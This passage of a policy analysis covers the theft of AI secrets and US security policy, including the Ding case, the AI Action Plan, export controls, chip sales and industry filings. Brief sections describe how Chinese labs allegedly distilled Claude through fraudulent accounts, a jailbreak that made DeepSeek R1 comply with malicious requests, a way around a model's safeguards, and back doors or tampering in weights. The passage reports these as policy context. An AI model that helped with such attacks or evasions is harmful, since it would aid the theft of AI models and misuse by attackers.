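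Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The sentence also included nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By late October, the Justice Department was appealing to restore the espionage convictions and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

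Theft of trade secrets requires only that the thief intend to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that he intend or know that he will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The US Department of Justice pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads behind the charges. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

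On that evidence, Ding looks more like someone who stole for his own start-up and later sought state support than like a state agent. The Wire China (2026), which sent a reporter to the trial, described him as hoping to become a successful entrepreneur. In August Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", Mint reported. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though Ding may have been persistent in copying files and bad at hiding it.

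The case is therefore weak evidence of state espionage, unless the appeal changes the result, but strong evidence of insider risk. Google had cameras, guards, limits on network access from China and a system that logged data transfers. According to the indictment, only staff whose work required the secrets could open them. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports the defence's argument that many employees and contractors could open much of the material. If so, Google gave too many people access; if not, its restrictions still didn't stop someone who needed the files for his job. Google called him a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), so a lab cannot protect itself by watching only its senior researchers.

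Google found the main theft about 19 months after the first upload. Its own records contained the evidence, but it searched them thoroughly only after hearing about the Beijing pitch. An intelligence agency that followed Chinese start-ups might have noticed Ding's job talks in 2022 and warned Google much earlier. But agencies would also have to screen out thousands of engineers with innocent job offers abroad, and a lab can check for unusual uploads without their help.

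The government also punished companies that Google would have struggled to reach. AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that on 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to it. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had first used that February against a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out that the law is useful because lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves, or those who benefit from the theft, are overseas.

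MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (The Straits Times). Prosecutors had alleged that Ding signed over 7 per cent of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called stealing of trade secrets" (AP). The sanctions may freeze assets in the United States and restrict banking, but they came almost three years after the pitch and cannot recover the files. They are more likely to deter future investors from backing similar pitches.

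### What the plan told agencies to do

The AI Action Plan lists one recommended action under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". In AGORA's copy, the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and "other appropriate members of the IC [intelligence community]" should "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to help companies "actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and "insider threats". According to the introductory text, the government must address risks to companies' staff, intellectual property and systems.

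This item in the plan comes closest to meeting the requests for help against spies, and its reference to insiders goes beyond what Anthropic asked for. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's emphasis on the security of frontier labs, arguing that labs were not equipped to stop China or other rivals from stealing their weights and research secrets. Steptoe noted that the item followed criminal charges over the alleged theft of AI secrets from American companies.

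But the item commits agencies to little more than working with the labs. It sets no budget or deadline, and it doesn't specify what the agencies should produce, which companies count as "leading", or who decides if the lead agencies disagree. Companies have no duty to take part, report a theft or fix a weakness that an agency finds. A department could satisfy the wording by giving a few briefings or by assigning a permanent team to work with each lab.

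The AI Action Plan's intelligence item is under a different heading, "Enable AI Adoption", next to one on how quickly foreign militaries and spy agencies are taking up AI. Under it, the Intelligence Community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP are to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security.

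Anthropic got most of its second request, though "prioritize" is weaker than making the subject a top priority. It did not get its first, because the item gives no role to the labs or the Five Eyes partners. The item also sets no budget or date. Including CAISI may partly make up for these gaps, since its staff test models and talk to developers, and could explain the technical details to intelligence analysts. The detailed ranking of intelligence priorities is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether foreign AI has moved up.

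### The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act

Some members of Congress wanted a more specific assignment. In June 2025, a month before the plan came out, a bipartisan House group that included the leaders of the committee on competition with China introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The bill would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The agency would identify weak points in data centres and labs, determine which secrets would help a rival most, and recommend ways to detect and stop theft.

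The bill would also require the NSA to identify what level of security would call for substantial government involvement in developing AI, and to consider a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a highly secure government facility. This goes well beyond the companies' requests, since a lab that wants the government's help against hackers may not want it to take over development.

Unlike the plan's item, the bill put one agency in charge, required a finished product and set dates for reporting to Congress. It imposed no security duties on companies. Congress then gave the NSA the similar task of producing guidance on protecting AI, in the intelligence part of the defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025.

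The ten practices that the NSA published with NIST and CISA in October 2026 mainly address AI agents that act without instructions, rather than engineers working for a foreign government. Guidance on spies would be most useful if the NSA explained which methods it had seen them use against labs, but the NSA would also have the strongest reasons to keep those details classified. A lab without staff who hold security clearances might receive only general advice, much of which it could already find in RAND's published list of controls.

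### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still using distillation to copy American models. OpenAI said people linked to DeepSeek had got around OpenAI's restrictions by sending requests through other firms' services, which hid where the requests came from.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a second-hand summary, attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

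The copying company writes questions about a skill it wants, such as fixing software. It sends them to Claude, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the good ones. It never obtains Claude's weights, and its model may learn only some of Claude's abilities. The copying is hard to spot because the traffic can look ordinary. The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

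The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek's researchers had responded to earlier suspicions in *Nature* in September 2025, writing that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that web pages used in its training might contain text written by such models.

Sceptics questioned both the harm and Anthropic's right to complain. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference to its models. If each contained 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), they would provide 300 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions that a developer uses in initial training. But a company needs far fewer examples to teach a finished model a particular skill. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes using about 800,000 examples to pass its reasoning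 to smaller models. The harm from 150,000 well-chosen exchanges is therefore uncertain, while MiniMax's 13 million are much harder to dismiss.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accused it of hypocrisy for taking other people's work to train its own models. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. That weakens its moral position but doesn't affect whether the fraudulent accounts existed. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic published totals, not the underlying logs, and benefits commercially if the government restricts its rivals.

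It is also doubtful that distillation counts as espionage. Anthropic accused three companies, not the Chinese government, and the companies obtained answers that Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic itself calls distillation a common and legitimate way for labs to make cheaper versions of their own models. It bases its accusation on the companies' false accounts and violations of its terms of service. Answers from a public service would be harder for prosecutors to treat as trade secrets than the internal designs Ding took.

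The White House sided with the companies in an April 2026 memo to federal agencies. In it, Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the administration would share information about these campaigns with American developers, help the developers coordinate, work with them on defences, and explore ways to hold the groups accountable. Chinese officials rejected the accusation as groundless.

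The memo brought the government closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI had requested in 2025, at least for distillation. Agencies may be able to connect accounts at several labs to the same foreign company, which no lab could do from its own records. The labs would still have to block the accounts themselves. They will lose honest customers if they block too readily, but the copying company may already have the answers it wanted by the time they have proof.

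## China as an argument, and controls on exporting model weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wrote to OSTP about keeping America ahead in AI, but OpenAI mentioned China far more often than the other two. The words China, PRC (People's Republic of China) and CCP (Chinese Communist Party) appear 34 times in OpenAI's filing, four times in Anthropic's and twice in Google's.

Lehane used "PRC" 19 times, "CCP" 12 times and "China" three times. Half of these mentions are in his covering letter, which contrasts "democratic AI" with AI built by a party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Ten are in the chapter on export controls, four in copyright, two in infrastructure and one in preemption. The chapter on government adoption, where he asked for faster facility clearances, has none.

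He used the contest with China to support requests that have little to do with security. He argued that state AI laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. On copyright, he expected Chinese developers to train on protected works whatever the law said, and he said "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies could not do the same.

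Anthropic named China twice when discussing chips, once when discussing model testing and once in its conclusion. Its section on lab security doesn't name China, referring instead to "adversaries", "bad actors" and "certain nations" to which the United States denies chips. China is plainly the main country meant, but the general wording suits the requests, since a channel to the NSA would be just as useful against Russian hackers.

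Google mentioned China only when discussing patents. It wanted to keep a procedure for challenging patents that the government had granted by mistake, and noted that US patent grants to China had risen by more than 30 per cent in a year. Google also asked for preemption and for copyright rules that allow training on public material, much as OpenAI did, but it supported both requests with general arguments about innovation and a "global AI competition".

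### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek had released R1 less than two months before the filings. Anyone could download the model's weights, and its quality surprised investors so much that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

Lehane described R1 as "at best on par with several US models", but thought it showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment the United States restricts. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, making them dangerous in critical infrastructure. He also said that Chinese law required DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and that its models more readily explained how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.

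These warnings apply to different ways of using R1. Using DeepSeek's app sends data to a Chinese company, but running the downloaded weights on an American server doesn't have to. Hidden behaviour in the weights would be a risk in both cases, and is hard to rule out by testing. Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving evidence. A Chinese hedge fund had financed the company, and a company can be subject to an authoritarian government's orders without being run by that government.

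Anthropic was more restrained. Although R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, the company said the model did not have abilities that directly threatened national security. It used R1 to argue that the government should be able to test future models quickly, whether Chinese or American. This is a better use of the evidence, because later models may give malicious users better answers than R1 does.

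### Could one theft undo the chip controls?

Anthropic's warning that one theft could undermine the export controls assumes that they work by limiting training, and that a thief who copies the weights gets the results of that training without the chips. How much the controls would still hinder him depends on how many chips he needs to run the model. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so for the two-terabyte model in the earlier example he would need:

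2,000 gigabytes ÷ 96 gigabytes ≈ 21 chips

In practice, he would probably use three servers of eight chips each, which leaves some memory for the work. Training such a model can take tens of thousands of chips for months. A spy agency that wanted a stolen model for a small team of hackers would therefore need very few chips, and export controls could hardly stop it from getting them. The controls would be a much bigger obstacle to a company that wanted to offer the model to the public.

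Anthropic's July 2025 response to the AI Action Plan explained that the newest models give better answers when they can do more computing on each task, and that the speed at which a chip reads its memory limits this. It said no Chinese-made chip matched the H20 in that respect. This is a good argument for restricting the H20, but it weakens the claim that theft would give an adversary "immediate access" to what the controls withhold, because a thief with few chips would get less out of the model than its owner does. Together, the two arguments better support a warning that chip sales make theft more rewarding.

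A stolen model also loses value as newer ones appear, but some of its uses don't depend on how it compares with them. A model that can find unknown flaws in a country's banking software stays dangerous until someone fixes the flaws. The thief can also use the stolen model to generate training data for their own models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise another difficulty. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Most of the leading Chinese models were open-weight. On that estimate, a thief who stole the best American model would have it several months before he could download something similar for free. WorldECR (2025) quotes the economist Martin Chorzempa as saying that if Chinese firms keep publishing strong open models, "advanced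 capabilities will proliferate no matter what the US does".

Anthropic could answer that seven months is a long time if AI is improving quickly, and that an average over many tests may hide a larger gap in the most dangerous skills. Some of the catching up may also have come from distilling American models. The answer is most convincing for a model withheld from the public, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in 2026. A foreign agency that stole its weights would have had a tool with no ready substitute, and could have run it on a few servers.

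### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which tried to control both chips and model weights. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. Most of the world was in between, with caps on how much computing power each country could import.

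The rule would also have created the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, described the covered models as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. "Dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes. The rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one.

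An export control of this kind limits where the owner may put the weights, but it cannot stop hackers, because they don't apply for licences. A lab that wants to run its best model in a foreign data centre needs a licence, and officials can require security measures before granting one. The control can also help prosecutors, because an employee who knowingly takes controlled weights abroad without a licence commits an export offence even if he did not intend to help a foreign government. The judge found that intention unproven in the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer.

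### What the companies wanted from the rule

Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule. It asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", without saying which weights or what restrictions. It was more specific about chips. Under the rule, buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review. These orders did not count towards their country's cap, so ten front companies could have ordered 17,000 chips between them. Anthropic proposed lowering the 1,700-chip limit and giving BIS more money for enforcement. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to meet three conditions before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips: align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

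Lehane was much less keen on controlling weights. He wrote that controls, "if any", should balance protecting American inventions against getting other countries to use American models instead of Chinese ones. This position has some logic, since a country that cannot host an American model may choose a Chinese one that it can download for free. It also suited OpenAI's plans, since the company wanted to expand abroad and published two open-weight models in August 2025. Anthropic published no weights, so it had less to lose from restrictions on them.

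Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers but moving more countries into the top one and abolishing the caps. To qualify, a country would commit to democratic principles in its use of AI and present a low risk of diverting chips. In return for easier access, data centres there might have to meet security conditions, which could include:

- no relationships with the armed forces or intelligence services of China and its allies, and no work for their missions or for human rights violators;
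- no Chinese-made equipment or models that violate privacy or create a risk of theft;
- corporate control by companies with headquarters in top-tier countries;
- regularly updated rules on cybersecurity, model weights and staff, preferably the same in every top-tier country.

Middle-tier countries would face stricter terms, such as extra controls on corporate governance and hardware features that make it harder to divert chips.

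The conditions would address several possible routes for spying. Barring Chinese companies from ownership would deny them the access that owners have, and common rules would stop data centres from moving to whichever ally had the weakest ones. But Lehane said only that the requirements "could include" these measures, and did not say who would inspect the sites. Corporate control also would not protect the weights from the host government, which could send police into the building. Anthropic raised this problem when it warned against storing weights in authoritarian countries with cheap energy.

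Google complained that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. To get a general authorisation, a large American provider would have had to keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. Those limits would have directly affected Google, which runs data centres around the world. The company supported better funding for BIS and faster licensing, but took no position on export controls on model weights.

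### The rescission and the plan

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the bureau's head, told his officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau promised a replacement and issued guidance the same day on Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and smuggling.

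Rescinding the rule also ended the control on exporting model weights, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists among the rule's main provisions. OpenAI and Google had got rid of the caps and quotas they disliked, but nothing replaced the security conditions. Nine days later, OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, which the rule had placed in the middle tier. The government could still attach conditions to individual chip licences, but they would depend on each negotiation.

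Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean* noted that the rule had still not been formally rescinded when the AI Action Plan appeared in July. The plan proposes no export control on weights. AGORA's copy of the plan instead encourages developers to publish them, because open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". The plan leaves each developer to decide whether to publish, and recommends giving researchers and start-ups more computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models.

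Promoting open models is compatible with guarding closed ones, since a developer can publish one model and protect another. But the plan never says whether some models would be too dangerous to publish. Lab security can't protect weights once they are public, because anyone can download them, including a foreign spy agency.

On chips, the plan was closer to what Anthropic wanted. It recommends:

- exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether they have reached a forbidden country;
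- a joint effort by the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies to enforce controls around the world, with more checks on buyers where smuggling is likely;
- new controls on components of the machines that make chips;
- pressure on allies to adopt similar controls, with tariffs as one possible penalty.

Location checks can be fairly simple. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The test can show that a chip is near Singapore, where its owner says it is, but not who is using it.

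A separate item supports exporting complete packages of American hardware and models to allies, provided the deals meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". This is the closest the plan comes to OpenAI's conditions for data centres abroad, but it does not list the requirements.

The plan tells CAISI to look for hidden back doors in adversaries' models, compare their abilities with those of American models, and publish research on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. This covers Anthropic's request for the government to test foreign models and most of Lehane's concerns about DeepSeek. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It reported that they performed worse than the American models it tested, and that R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used,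 compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted the export of Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

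The government was concerned about misuse by customers, not theft. It had apparently learned of a way around the models' safeguards that could help hackers find software flaws. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only a narrow technique, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

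Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the order went further than the diffusion rule. The rule would have controlled the weights, a file that a company can send abroad. Lutnick's letter treated answering a foreign customer's question over the internet as an export, even though the weights stay where they are. For years BIS had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the bureau regulate such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

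On 26 June the government allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Those promises resemble Anthropic's 2025 offer to report misuse, but this time it made them under pressure.

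Anthropic had asked for restrictions on "certain" weights, which is very different from an order against all foreign users of two models. Still, the episode shows a risk in its request. The government can impose controls by sending one company a letter on a Friday evening that takes effect at once, without publishing a rule that lets every developer see which models are covered. OpenAI had just limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request when its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

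### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic asked the government to control the H20, officials told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia expected to lose billions of dollars. In July, about a week before the plan came out, the administration reversed course and said it would grant licences. Anthropic objected in its response to the plan, arguing that the sales would relieve China's shortage of chips without persuading the "Chinese Communist Party" to stop developing its own. Anthropic's March filing had not used that name. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

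Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing power. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that allowed this, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could sell China no more than half the number of chips it sold for use in the United States. Independent testers had to examine the chips in the United States, where a 25 per cent tariff applied on arrival. Buyers also had to screen their own customers.

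None of these conditions prevents a buyer from running stolen weights. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with 16 chips in all could hold the two-terabyte model. Financial Express reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. Each company could therefore hold about 625 copies of the model. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

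On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that Jensen Huang, who had campaigned hardest for the sales, had lost his post as chief executive the week before. China was also holding up imports, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

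A day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centres. Renting chips abroad had been an obvious way around the controls, since the chips never entered China. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The rule should also make stolen weights harder to use on a large scale, although a spy agency would probably not have trusted a foreign data centre with them anyway.

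### Commercial aims and a real threat

Critics can point out that the companies usually used the China argument to ask for things they also wanted for other reasons. OpenAI would benefit from weaker state laws, freer use of copyrighted works and larger foreign markets even if China had no AI industry. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians made a similar complaint about copyright in a March 2025 letter to OSTP, arguing that America could lead in AI without letting OpenAI and Google use creative work for free.

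The plan doesn't address copyright, but Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues report in *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan* that Trump raised it when he presented the plan. He said developers could not be expected to pay for every article a model learns from, and added, "China's not doing it."

Anthropic had commercial interests too. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers who sell similar services for less, and Anthropic buys chips but doesn't sell them. When Anthropic called for stricter controls in the spring of 2025, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Nvidia had even more money at stake, and later evidence counts against its accusation. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case against a network accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In November 2026, The Indian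 Express described a study that found numerical traces in Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Nvidia chips.

The companies can also cite Ding's theft, the distillation campaigns and the hackers who misused Claude as evidence that the threat is real. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives alone don't show whether the warning is true. Anthropic's concern is harder to dismiss as a sales tactic because the company was willing to lose revenue over it. In September 2025 it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, and one of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

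The Chinese espionage OpenAI cites is a good reason to share intelligence with labs and set security conditions for data centres abroad, but a poor reason to override state rules on protecting models. Google didn't mention Linwei Ding, its former engineer charged in 2024 with stealing its AI trade secrets, in its filing.

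## Other filings, and where the plan's security items came from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent three of the roughly 755 filings from organisations. Other developers answered the consultation, but those whose requests are known mostly left out lab security. Some research groups asked for more than Anthropic did, which makes it harder to credit any one company with the plan's security items.

### Developers that asked for little or nothing

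*FMF Response* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, contains no request to protect weights or laboratories, although the Forum already had a programme of work on securing frontier models. The Forum wanted research on measuring what models can do, government testing for biological, nuclear and cyber dangers, and closer work with foreign testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Its closest request to lab security was for agencies to share information about the national security risks of advanced AI.

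An industry body tends to file what all its members can accept. Meta was releasing its models for free while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain weights, so the two would have struggled to agree on what to say about protecting weights.

Amazon and Microsoft run data centres that hold other labs' models as well as their own, so a theft from Anthropic or OpenAI could begin at one of those sites. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Amazon asked for simpler energy rules, international standards, training for workers and more AI in government. Microsoft asked for a better electricity grid, access to publicly funded data, laws against deepfake fraud, and more use of AI in defence and cybersecurity. PYMNTS lists no request for lab security from either company, but its summary is short and could easily have left one out. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity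 firm, did ask for strong protection of AI systems and their training data.

xAI may not have filed at all. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*, collected filings from companies and campaign groups and did not mention one from xAI. Neither did PYMNTS. These round-ups covered a few dozen of more than 10,000 comments, so they can't rule out a filing. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was advising Trump in the White House that spring and hardly needed a public consultation to make his views known.

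IBM, Meta and Hugging Face wrote about openness. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), dated 28 February, set out four priorities, none of them lab security. IBM argued that publishing weights makes models safer because more people can find and fix their flaws, and it wanted future export controls to "focus on hardware, not AI model weights or software".

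Meta similarly warned that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for the rest of the world, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention the researchers who had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

Hugging Face (2025), which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, did discuss security at some length, but none of its proposals would stop a spy from stealing a model. It wanted better documentation of how developers build their systems, and wanted them to apply the ordinary cybersecurity lessons of the past few decades. It also recommended open models for the most sensitive users, who can run them on machines with no outside connection.

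### What an open developer still has to protect

Developers that publish all their weights would gain little from government help in guarding them, because anyone can already download them. Asking for that help might even hurt their business, since officials who come to see weights as a national secret may then restrict publishing them. These companies' silence therefore reflects their business more than the threat to labs in general.

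Open developers have some secrets too. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta lost control over who could use the model, though it made the next version available to almost everyone that July. A developer may also publish its weights but keep its training data and methods secret.

A developer that releases open models may also keep a stronger one private. By August 2026 Meta was using a proprietary model, Muse Spark, to train its open Glimmer models by distillation, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta therefore had more to protect from theft in 2026 than you would expect from its 2025 filing.

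For the published models, tampering is a greater danger than copying. An attacker who altered a popular model before its release could put a hidden flaw into thousands of products. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the file so users can check their copies, but the fingerprint won't help if the attacker interfered during training.

Some respondents doubted that secrecy would work for long. MIT's computer science laboratory wrote that neither open nor closed licensing would keep AI from "determined, well-resourced adversaries", according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say*. That may be true eventually, but keeping a finished model from a foreign state for a year would give defenders time to prepare.

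### What the research groups asked for

The fullest set of security requests outside Anthropic's filing is in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). The non-profit wanted NIST to write standards for algorithms and training data, and standards for model weights equivalent to levels 4 and 5 on RAND's scale, which are designed to protect against attacks by the most capable states. It also asked the government to make AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector under the Department of Homeland Security, and to give developers classified briefings about cyber threats.

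It also proposed a trial scheme for sharing threat information, with the Energy Department's CRISP programme as one possible model. Electricity companies in CRISP place sensors at the edge of their networks. The sensors send traffic data to a national laboratory, where analysts compare it with what the government knows, including classified intelligence. The companies then receive warnings they can act on.

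For a lab, this could shorten the slow process of agreeing on an unclassified warning. Government analysts could search the lab's traffic for a hostile server without first telling the lab which server worried them. In return, the lab would have to let officials see which outside machines its own machines communicate with. A company with foreign customers might find it hard to explain this access to them.

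The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, focused on level 5, the top of RAND's scale. In its *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* (2025), it asked the government to help labs prepare for level 5 but let each lab decide whether to adopt it. The think tank's SL5 Task Force was working on designs and prototypes that would let an American lab reach that level within one to three months of choosing to.

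The think tank reasoned that level 5 slows researchers down, so a lab may not want it until its models become much more valuable, and by then it would be too late to start designing. It expected models to become that valuable in perhaps one or two years. Preparing early is sensible, but leaving the decision to the labs gives each a reason to wait, because the first to tighten its security will work more slowly than its rivals. The timetable also looks ambitious. A lab can change its access rules in three months but cannot rebuild a data centre, so it would need suitable buildings in advance.

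The think tank also asked for limited antitrust exemptions so that labs could work together on security problems that each would otherwise pay to solve alone. No frontier developer covered here asked for them, though the exemptions would have helped them all.

Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, proposed designating frontier models as critical infrastructure so that developers would have to report cyber incidents, Lima-Strong wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had asked for voluntary arrangements.

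The plan adopted some of these ideas but changed who would benefit. Two days after the plan appeared, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) welcomed the standards for military and intelligence data centres but noted that private labs "also need such protections". The plan did not make AI a critical infrastructure sector or exempt the labs from antitrust law.

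### What the government had already decided

Several requests were for things President Biden had already ordered. On 24 October 2024 he signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which made it policy to protect American AI from foreign spies and to assist companies where necessary. His officials said at the time that it made foreign operations against the American AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority and directed agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information.

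Anthropic cited the memorandum in its filing. The Frontier Model Forum also referred to "recent AI National Security Memorandums" when it asked agencies to share information. Both were partly asking Trump to continue Biden's work. Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which called for the memorandum, but not the memorandum itself.

Biden had also made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for developers that wanted their models tested. This weakens the case that CAISI became industry's main contact because OpenAI proposed a single "front door", since the administration could have kept an existing arrangement under a new name.

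The precedent for Anthropic's request about foreign AI projects is less exact. Biden's memorandum emphasized foreign spying against American developers, while Anthropic wanted agencies to watch what foreign developers were building. The agencies already did some of this, and their public threat assessment of March 2025 discussed China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

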